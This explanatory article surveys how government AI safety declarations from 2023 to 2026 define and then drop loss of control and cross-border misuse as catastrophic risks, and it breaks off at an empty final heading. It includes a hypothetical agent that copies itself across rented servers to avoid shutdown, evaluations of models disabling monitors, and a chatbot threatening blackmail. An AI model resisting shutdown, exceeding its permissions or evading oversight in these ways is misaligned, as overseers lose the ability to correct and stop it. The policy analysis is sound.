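# Loss of control and cross-border misuse as catastrophic risks in official AI safety declarations

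## What do governments mean by loss of control and by misuse across borders?

Since 2023, governments have said in joint statements that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe through loss of control or misuse. In a loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Misuse crosses borders when that person, the system's developer and the victims are not all in the same country.

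The United Kingdom hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a paper on the meeting's scope, named misuse and loss of control as the two categories of risk on which the summit would focus. In *What does the future of AI look like?*, Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, called them the areas of "biggest potential risk for the global community".

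### Frontier AI, and the texts about it

Both categories concern frontier AI: the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can write an essay, debug a program and answer a chemistry question, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as playing chess. In the UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the frontier consists of models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", plus some narrow systems with dangerous abilities. (Models for bioengineering were the British example of the latter.)

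The word "today's" means that the frontier changes as models improve. A model at the frontier in November 2023 is far behind it three years later, so a government that endorsed texts in both years used the same term for quite different models. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had objected to the term before the summit, calling it "an undefinable moving-target term" and complaining that it leaves existing models out of regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*.

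Most official texts about frontier AI are declarations, political texts that governments endorse but that do not bind them in law. The Department of Justice Canada describes such texts as generally non-binding, with political or moral force, and contrasts them with treaties, which bind the states that conclude them whatever their title. A signature does not show that a text is binding. The leaders of six countries, including Canada and France, signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November 2026 alongside executives of Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish news report. Yet the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions for it, according to Libnanews's *International security of the AI* (2026).

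A voluntary commitment is a company's promise about its own conduct, for example to test a model before release. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review that governments initiated at Bletchley. Companies can change their minds about such promises, which is why Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, wanted the Paris summit of February 2025 to turn them into requirements, as Olson reported in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*.

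Laws create duties that a court or regulator can enforce, but not every government document is a law. The American draft guidelines in NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* come from a government institute and deal directly with misuse, but they are voluntary.

### Loss of control

The governments at Bletchley wrote of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a loose phrase that could cover even a brief problem. The British scope paper used the more definite term "loss of control", but explained it only as risks from advanced systems that people would want to align with their values. That explanation describes the systems but not what happens to them.

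Bengio and other scientists define loss of control more precisely, as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside of anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible.

The phrase "one or more systems" means that the definition covers a single model, many copies of one model, or a mix of products from different companies. Multiple systems need not act together to meet it.

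A system is "outside of anyone's control" only if no one can influence how it behaves, including by adjusting or halting it. If thieves steal a model and run it on their own machines, the developer has lost control of it but the thieves still control it, so this is theft and perhaps misuse rather than loss of control.

The condition about cost separates loss of control from an ordinary malfunction, in which a system fails to work as its developer or user intended but the operators can stop it. Bengio and colleagues recount how an early version of a leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, hack and expose him. Nobody intended that output, but the operators could still alter the chatbot or take it offline. Bengio and colleagues also classify loss of control as a malfunction, the extreme case.

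Officials may be able to shut down an AI system but unable to accept the consequences, for example if their country's payments run through it. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a summit discussion paper that did not state official policy, described how this could happen. People hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheap or effective, and taking back control becomes harder. The paper also described a second route, in which AI systems actively increase their own influence. Bengio and colleagues call the first "passive" loss of control and the second "active", and their chapter on loss of control deals with the active kind.

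Even the 2026 report defines loss of control in two slightly different ways. Its main definition includes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly, while its glossary instead requires "no clear path to regaining control". A case with a clear but extremely costly path would meet the main definition and arguably fail the glossary's. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the literature and found that usage elsewhere varies far more.

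Bengio and colleagues argue that active loss of control requires three conditions to hold together. The system must have the capabilities to undermine control, such as evading monitoring or carrying out long plans. It must have a propensity to use those capabilities to undermine control. And people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the access and permissions to do damage.

A harmful propensity usually comes from misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. The report describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

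Governments and companies look for such things through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do (capability) or tends to do (propensity). A tester might check whether a model can copy itself to a new server, or whether it switches off a simulated monitor that is blocking its task. These tests provide much less information about the third condition, because it depends on what customers later connect the model to.

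In a hypothetical case, a shipping company tells an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to keep a booking service online whatever happens, and gives it permission to rent servers. When engineers schedule a shutdown, the agent copies itself to rented machines in four countries and opens new accounts to pay for them. The engineers switch off the original. If that or a few phone calls to hosting firms are enough to end the problem, the incident is an alarming malfunction. It is a loss of control if the copies keep making copies and neither the company, the hosting firms nor the police can find them all, even though nobody intended any harm.

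### Misuse, and how it crosses borders

Misuse requires a human user, an intention to harm, and help from the AI system. Without that intention, the harm is an accident, as when a patient follows a chatbot's bad advice about a medicine. The Bletchley text marks this distinction with the phrase "intentional misuse". Aligning a model with its user does not prevent misuse, because a model that helps a poisoner is doing what its user wants.

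Whether AI helped is the hardest element to establish. A criminal who asks a chatbot for something he could have found in a library has used AI but gained little from it. The risk that matters for policy is the marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what existing tools already allow. In a 2023 discussion paper, the UK government acknowledged that studies of AI and laboratory science had not yet controlled for what a person could do with a web search.

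Governments worry most about misuse involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or materials. Official documents differ on whose misuse they cover. British officials announced a focus on non-state actors, meaning people or groups who do not act for a government, such as criminals and terrorists, in both the scope paper and the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The declaration does not set this limit, so "intentional misuse", read literally, also covers one state's attack on another. Bengio and colleagues report that state-associated attackers are already using general-purpose AI in their operations.

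Nor did the governments at Bletchley write "cross-border misuse". The border comes from a separate paragraph, where they stated that many risks arising from AI are "inherently international in nature" and therefore best addressed through international cooperation. That sentence covers "many risks" without naming them, and gives no reason. Joining it to misuse is an interpretation, though an easy one to defend, because misuse can cross a border in several ways:

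- The attacker can work from abroad. Cyberattacks have never required the attacker to be in the room, and AI assistance does not change that.
- A small number of developers serve users around the world. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by the time of the 2026 report. For many of them the developer is a foreign company under foreign law.
- Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and then run it in private and modify it. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall such models and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. One of the Bletchley discussions had reached the same view about withdrawal, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023). A stolen model presents the same problem.
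- The harm can travel by itself. Pathogens and self-copying malware do so, and so do failures in shared infrastructure. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) mentions the voltage surge of 2025 that cut power across Spain and Portugal, as an example of how an outage cascades.

Cross-border misuse is misuse in which the user, the model's developer and the victims are not all in the same country. For example, a man in one country might use a chatbot run by a company in a second country to get help with code that disables a waterworks in a third, by splitting his request into harmless-looking pieces. The evidence of his requests would be on the company's servers and he would be within reach of his own country's police, but the country with the damaged waterworks would have neither the evidence nor the suspect. If he had instead downloaded an open-weight model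 and run it at home, the company would have no record of his requests and no account to close.

Loss of control can also cross borders, as when the shipping company's agent rented servers in four countries. The declarations describe AI risks in general as international, not only misuse.

### What "catastrophic" adds

The Bletchley governments saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They did not define "catastrophic" with a number, and most later declarations do not either. The British National Risk Register, a public list of the emergencies for which the country plans, does score each risk for impact. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reported that an edition published after the 2020 one associated the catastrophic score with more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage. Pandemics, nuclear accidents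 and large-scale CBRN attacks qualified. Cyberattacks on infrastructure scored only 3 out of 5, or "moderate", yet cybersecurity was one of the two domains, with biotechnology, that the Bletchley governments singled out for special concern.

The register's figures can serve as a minimum threshold for catastrophic harm, which would then mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage, or anything worse, up to the end of humanity. But no declaration adopts this threshold. The register also estimates likelihood, which the Bletchley text does not. The 2026 edition puts the likelihood of a catastrophic pandemic at 5 to 25 per cent.

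Loss of control is not catastrophic by definition. The booking agent would be expensive and embarrassing, but might never hurt anyone. The British discussion paper argues that for the risk to be catastrophic, AI would first have to be given, or take, some power over very important systems, such as armed forces or finance. Misuse must also meet a further condition to be catastrophic, since most fraud and hacking do far less harm than that.

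Leaving "catastrophic" undefined lets governments endorse the word whether or not they believe that losing control of AI could lead to human extinction. Bengio and colleagues record that some experts consider that outcome plausible and others consider it fanciful. An opinion piece, Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, claims that policymakers chose the neighbouring term "AI safety" for its malleability because they were embarrassed to validate fears of extinction and afraid to dismiss them. This is a critic's guess at motive, but it would explain equally well why no number is attached to "catastrophic". Because the word is so vague, a signatory never has to agree that an event, however bad, counts as catastrophic.

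Pairing the two risks helps drafters in a similar way, because the text then covers both misuse, which requires a bad actor, and loss of control, which does not. A government that doubts machines could ever escape human control can still sign because it fears terrorists with a pathogen, and a government with the opposite worry can sign because the text also names loss of control. The categories can overlap, since a bad actor could deliberately instruct a system to escape control. The division has lasted nonetheless. Three years after Bletchley, the Paris Call's provisions on evaluation cover malicious use and loss of control, according to Libnanews.

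## How did the two risks enter official texts in 2023 and 2024?

Governments first named misuse and loss of control together in several documents issued between 25 October and 2 November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers described both risks much more precisely. China endorsed the 2023 wording but not the 2024 wording.

### The week before Bletchley

The British discussion paper came first, on 25 October. UK government officials wrote it to explain why they wanted more research into AI risk. They admitted that they had concentrated on evidence for the risks, although some experts thought some of the risks were overstated. The paper's web page listed misuse, social harms and loss of control, while the summit's scope paper included only misuse and loss of control.

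Officials had firmer sources for misuse than for loss of control. The UK government announced that a companion report, which drew partly on intelligence assessments, had concluded that generative AI would make attackers more capable and their attacks more effective. Officials relied on expert opinion for loss of control, and the experts disagreed. In a passage reproduced in the forum post *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI: capabilities and risks” Discussion Paper*, officials wrote that many experts feared a permanent and catastrophic loss of control, but that this remained a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

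The AI agents of 2023 gave little cause for alarm. AutoGPT, the best publicised, prompted a language model to write a plan and then carry it out step by step, but officials reported that such agents often got stuck in loops or failed at a crucial step. Officials worried more about unexpected abilities. Developers could forecast how well a larger model would predict the next word of a text, but not which practical skills it would gain, and users kept finding abilities that tests had missed. Better prompts or a little extra training could also make a model more capable at a tiny fraction of the original cost, so many people could do this once they had the model.

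On 30 October 2023 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced AI, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a record by the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists seven kinds of risk that developers should pay attention to when testing. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons come first, because AI could "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors", wording that leaves room for states too. Offensive cyber capabilities come second, though the code notes that they can also help defenders and may be appropriate to include in a product.

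The code does not contain the term "loss of control". The closest it comes is a line on the risks of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". Read literally, this includes copying that someone approved, such as when an engineer tells a model to back itself up. The ministers at Seoul later added the condition that nobody had approved it. The G7 leaders did not mention extinction, and they put self-replication in the same list as bias and privacy. The Australian technology magazine Information Age therefore stretched the text in *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* when it took this line and the one on weapons as tacit support for the view that AI threatens humanity's existence.

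They also promised to find ways to check whether developers followed the code. The first public reports from companies appeared on 22 April 2025, almost eighteen months later. CAIDP lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations that reported, along with Fayston Preparatory School, which suggests that the scheme had spread beyond the most advanced developers.

### An American order with legal force

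President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the same day as the G7 agreement. In it, he directed the Secretary of Commerce to impose reporting requirements on companies, which made the order binding in a way the G7 code was not.

The duties applied to developers of a "dual-use foundation model". Under the definition in the Federal Register (2023), such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across a wide range of contexts, and performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of how a model could pose that risk:

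- It could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons.
- It could enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- It could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The first two examples are misuse. The third looks like loss of control, but the drafters did not specify who does the evading. The wording covers a model that deceives its operators, and perhaps also a criminal who uses a model to hide from the authorities. The context favours the first reading because the other two examples already cover attackers.

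A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. Paul Scharre explained in annotations for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, that this was because anyone who has the model can often train the safeguards away for a few hundred dollars.

Companies would have to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, which attack a system to find its flaws. Until official guidance on such tests existed, companies would have to describe any results they already had on several subjects, including help for non-state actors with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". For the time being, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. For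 models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower.

Biden also addressed one form of cross-border misuse directly. He told the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report the identity of any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity, along with the training run itself. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information. The declarations of 2023 and 2024 contain nothing so specific about a user in one country and a supplier in another.

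The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025 with an order titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

### What the governments agreed at Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) lists the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia among them. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a minister said a week later that these governments represented a majority of the world's population and economy. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

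The governments paired the two risks in a single sentence, as "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control", wording that EU law later reused. They hedged by saying that substantial risks "may" arise and calling the misuse "potential".

The Bletchley Declaration then gave the same reason for concern that British officials had given the week before: the abilities of frontier models "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". This explains concern about loss of control better than concern about misuse, because a government can fear that a terrorist will use a chatbot even when it knows exactly what the chatbot can do.

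The governments were "especially concerned by such risks" in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and where frontier AI might amplify other risks such as disinformation. "Such risks" formally refers to both misuse and loss of control, but the examples fit misuse much better. It is easy to imagine hackers, poisoners and propagandists using AI in these fields, and the text contains no separate example of loss of control.

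All seven members of the G7 endorsed this text two days after agreeing to a more specific one. It omits the earlier text's references to chemical and nuclear weapons, non-state actors and self-replicating models. The wording is probably looser because China, India and Saudi Arabia also had to accept it, though this is a guess about the negotiations.

The UK government's text contains few commitments. The governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks through existing forums and future summits. Their joint agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in each country, which could differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They also promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and said they looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

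The governments said more about what companies should do. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. They encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". This is the second time the declaration mentions the two risks together, here as a reason for transparency. The governments did not promise in either passage to do anything by a date, or to stop a company from doing anything.

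### How the chair put it

The British hosts used stronger language in their own papers than the declaration did. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reported that participants found potential harms from "misuse, loss of control, and the potential for leaps in capability" to be "particularly pressing". The declaration had referred to "issues of control" and to risks that "may arise". The hosts also counted loss of control among "the most extreme risks of all".

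The UK government's notes on the first day's discussions, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), went further. Misuse and loss of control each had a separate roundtable. François-Philippe Champagne, a Canadian minister, chaired the one on misuse. Its summary treats the danger as already present but modest, stating that GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons.

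Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the discussion on loss of control, where participants were much less certain. They found current systems fairly easy to control, because these needed a human to prompt them, usually failed at long plans and could do little in the physical world. They concluded that current models posed no existential risk, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to substantially escape human control. But they also lacked the evidence to rule out that future frontier AI "could pose an existential threat". The summary then mentions the possibility of tighter restrictions on some frontier development, "or potentially even a pause".

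Loss of control therefore got the stronger remedy, a pause, although the evidence for it was weaker than the evidence for misuse. This can be defended because society can add safeguards against misuse as attackers improve, and will usually survive the first failures, but could not recover from a permanent loss of control. But a pause is expensive, and the roundtable participants noted that it would work only if governments could keep "bad actors" from evading it.

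Participants raised other demanding ideas over the two days. One was to treat some models as dangerous until proven safe, so that each must pass through "gates" before release. Others were for governments to test models early in training and for AI in critical infrastructure to have an infallible off-switch. Several people also expected that companies' voluntary promises would eventually need a legal basis.

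These passages show what concerned people at the summit, but they are weak evidence of what governments accepted. The hosts wrote them, usually without naming who made each proposal, and no government had to endorse them. Participants also disagreed about priorities. At the roundtable that Marietje Schaake of Stanford chaired, they applied the word "existential" to a different threat, the one that existing AI poses to democracy, human rights and equality.

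On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China discussed testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), it consisted of leaders from ten countries and the EU, along with executives from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The UK government described the result as an agreement on "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before their release, but the terms were softer. Governments would develop such testing "depending on their circumstances", and companies would support "appropriate" independent evaluation.

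### What changed at Seoul

The same ten countries and the EU produced the leaders' declaration at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The text, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), refers to "the broad range of risks from AI" but names neither misuse nor loss of control. Most of it is devoted to safety, innovation and inclusivity as three related goals. An annex sets out plans for scientific cooperation, including sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and building a network of national institutes.

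A day later, 27 countries and the EU gave more detail in a Ministerial Statement, which defined "severe risks" by what a model can do. It dealt first with misuse, stating that a severe risk could come from a model's ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or their means of delivery.

Each part of that wording limits the risk. "Meaningfully" excludes help that a person could easily have found elsewhere, which is the idea of marginal risk. "Non-state actors" excludes a government's own weapons programme. "Chemical or biological" excludes nuclear and radiological weapons, which the G7 and Biden had both included. The sentence also leaves out cyberattacks, although cybersecurity had been one of the two fields that the governments at Bletchley singled out. The list need not be complete, however, because ministers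 presented these as severe risks that "could" arise.

The wording has a practical advantage because governments could accept it without taking a new position on which weapons are wrong. Chemical and biological weapons are already illegal under treaties that most countries have joined, and ministers cited those treaties along with UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep such weapons away from non-state actors.

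Ministers described the second risk as a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They listed three ways this could happen: getting round safeguards, manipulation and deception, and "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human approval. The approval condition improves on the G7's wording on self-replication because it excludes a model that copies itself on an engineer's orders.

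Ministers considered only what a model is able to do when they described the weapons risk, because the intention comes from the user. They added "propensity", or what a model tends to do, for evading oversight, because there may be no user who wants that to happen. Capability and propensity match two of the conditions for active loss of control that Bengio and colleagues later set out. Ministers also wrote of preventing "the misuse or misalignment" of models, a clearer pair of terms than any in the Bletchley text.

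Evading oversight is still a lower threshold than loss of control. If a model deceives its monitor and its operators shut it down the next day, it has evaded oversight, but they never lost the ability to stop it. Ministers described an early warning sign, which is arguably more useful to an official deciding when to act. They also acknowledged that they needed more empirical data on highly capable agents.

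The table sets out how the official texts put each risk.

| Text | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, discussion paper, October 2023 | "misuse" | "loss of control" |
| G7, Hiroshima code, October 2023 | CBRN weapons, "including for non-state actors"; offensive cyber capabilities | models "making copies of themselves" |
| Executive Order 14110 in the Federal Register, October 2023 | CBRN weapons in the hands of "non-experts"; "powerful offensive cyber operations" | "evasion of human control or oversight" |
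| UK government, Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "intentional misuse" | "unintended issues of control" |
| UK government, Chair's Summary, November 2023 | "misuse" | "loss of control" |
| Australian government, Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | no mention | no mention |
| Australian government, Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | chemical or biological weapons in the hands of "non-state actors" | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" |

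Ministers also planned to identify thresholds, the levels at which the risk from a model would be severe unless reduced. They would work on these with companies, researchers and civil society, and had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first time that countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. The ministers' statement contains no threshold and no procedure to follow if a model crosses one.

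China, Brazil and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are not listed among the countries behind the Ministerial Statement, although the EU, of which Ireland is a member, did sign it. Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. The UK government reported that China took part in person and engaged in the discussions on safety. MLex (2024), a regulatory news service, reported that China was present at the ministerial meetings but was not part of the agreements.

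Neither gave a reason. The passage on weapons was probably not the obstacle, because China belongs to both of the weapons treaties that ministers cited. The passage on thresholds is a more likely one. China had also been absent from the Bletchley statement on testing, so twice in six months it took part in discussions of risk but did not join the document about measuring it. Two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, however, and China has set out its position in its own policy texts.

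### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the Seoul summit, the UK government announced. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Zhipu.ai thus accepted rules about severe risk, but the Chinese government did not join the ministers' statement the next day.

Each company committed to publishing a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, sets out what the framework should contain. The company assesses a model's risks before release and, as appropriate, during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless adequately reduced, and explains how it chose them. It also says which safeguards it will use to stay below those thresholds and what it will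 do if a model reaches one.

Suppose a developer decides that it could not tolerate a model that gives an untrained person real help in making a dangerous pathogen, and then finds in testing that its new model does this. It adds safeguards, perhaps a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, and estimates the remaining risk. The developer may go ahead if that risk falls below the threshold, but it has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard brings the risk low enough.

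This promise is much stronger than any the governments made about themselves. The word "develop" means that a company might have to abandon a model it had already spent a great deal of money on, even if it planned to keep the model in-house.

The companies still kept a good deal of freedom. Each sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether its own model has crossed them. The thresholds are supposed to be ones that people can check, but the text does not define "severe" or mention biological weapons or loss of control. A company could write a framework about pathogens, ignore models that evade oversight, and claim to have done what it promised. The companies also said their approaches "may evolve", provided they publish the changes and their reasons. A company could therefore raise a threshold just before its next model reached it and argue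 that it had complied with the commitments as written.

In the UK government's announcement, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and that countries would set the level at which a risk becomes severe. If countries never set theirs, each company would have to decide both levels itself.

### How far the companies have kept their word

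The promise to publish a safety policy is the easiest to check. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a public list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, it listed eleven companies with a published policy, although xAI's was still a draft. Seven companies that had made the commitments had published nothing, and IBM had summarised its existing practices without producing a framework.

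More companies joined after Seoul, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) recorded additions in February 2025. By that December, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the total had reached twenty and twelve companies had published policies, with Nvidia the only addition to the twelve since March. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen companies, the same number as in March, so the deadline had prompted most of the companies that were going to publish policies to do so.

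METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six companies in December that still had no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu are Chinese, and none of the twelve companies that had published a framework was. Mistral, which is French, had also taken part in the testing session at Bletchley. The lack of a framework matters most for companies that release open-weight models, because they cannot withdraw a model after releasing it.

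A published framework does not prove that a company follows it. Soon after the Seoul summit, the forum post *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* called the commitments close to the best one could hope for, but complained that people paid "almost no attention" to what such policies contain or whether companies follow them. Counting published frameworks does little to address that complaint. If a company never reports that a model has crossed a threshold, its models may be safe, its thresholds may be too high, or its tests may be poor. An outsider would need to see the test results to tell which, but the companies reserved the right to withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. They promised to share those details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, but only "as appropriate".

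## What became of the two risks at the Paris and New Delhi summits?

Governments mentioned neither misuse nor loss of control in the declarations from the next two summits, held in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. They wrote mostly about access to AI, growth, jobs and energy. Scientists and government institutes kept working on the risks, but gave misuse more prominence than loss of control.

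### The Paris Statement

France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), governments set six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation, good effects on jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. "Safe" is one of seven adjectives in the priority on trustworthy AI, listed between "ethical" and "secure".

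A short paragraph on "Trust and Safety" comes closest to the earlier declarations. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific risk they mentioned in the paragraph was to information integrity, which roughly means the spread of false or manipulated content. They promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". The UK government's text of the Bletchley Declaration lists cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as special concerns, but the Paris signatories kept only disinformation.

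They also left out the thresholds for severe risk. According to the Australian government's copy of the Seoul texts, ministers had hoped to have proposals for these thresholds ready by the Paris summit. The Paris Statement sets no new date.

The Canadian page lists 58 signatory countries, including China, India, France, Germany, Japan and Brazil, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The signatories include 22 of the 28 countries that first endorsed the Bletchley text. The six missing are Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

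### Why the United Kingdom and the United States did not sign

The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration. It objected that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", as quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A spokesperson denied that Britain was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US". Britain did sign other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

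Taken at face value, this means Britain refused to sign partly because the text contained too little about security. But ministers never said what they wanted added. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would suggest amendments, Vallance (2025) repeated the objection in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, and proposed none. Twycross (2025), another minister, gave the same reasons in a letter that July. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

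The United States did not immediately explain its decision, Reuters reported. In his speech to the summit, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to another Reuters report. Those priorities give the administration a reason to dislike the Bletchley agenda, but they hardly explain why it would reject a text that had already dropped most of that agenda.

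Two think tanks offer second-hand explanations. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* reports that they objected to mentions of the environment, a role for the United Nations and references to existential risk. The final text does not mention existential risk, so negotiators may have removed a reference from a draft, or the account may be wrong on this point. CSIS's account fits the published text better.

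### The New Delhi declaration

A year later, governments went further. The words "risk", "safety", "misuse" and "control" do not appear in the text of the New Delhi declaration that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published. Its seven themes, which the hosts called chakras, include science, skills, energy efficiency and wider access to AI resources.

The passage in the New Delhi text that comes nearest to the two risks is headed "Secure and Trusted AI", and one phrase in it closely resembles the Bletchley text. In 2023 governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", replacing "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "important".

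Governments also recognised "the importance of security in AI systems". This could mean protecting people from dangerous AI, or just protecting AI systems from hackers and thieves, which would cover only a small part of misuse, such as the theft of a model. They listed "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policies as remedies, and recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary online collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices.

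The wording of the security passage was settled before the summit. It already appears in its final form in the revised draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which was circulated to member states on 10 February, nine days before the date on the declaration.

The Indian ministry lists as endorsers 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Early reports gave lower totals, such as 86 countries in Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026), partly because governments were still joining. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala endorsed the text after the summit, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and Iran are on the ministry's list, as are all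 the original Bletchley countries except Nigeria and Türkiye.

| Text | Countries | United States | United Kingdom | China | Mentions both risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 at first | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Paris Statement, 2025 | 58 | no | no | yes | no |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 90 | yes | yes | yes | no |

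The American endorsement fits CSIS's account of Paris. The New Delhi text does not mention the United Nations, gender or diversity, all of which appear in the Paris Statement, and it twice refers to respect for national sovereignty or national laws. The British endorsement is harder to explain, because the British government had found too little about national security in the Paris Statement and the New Delhi text does not mention it.

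### Explanations for the change

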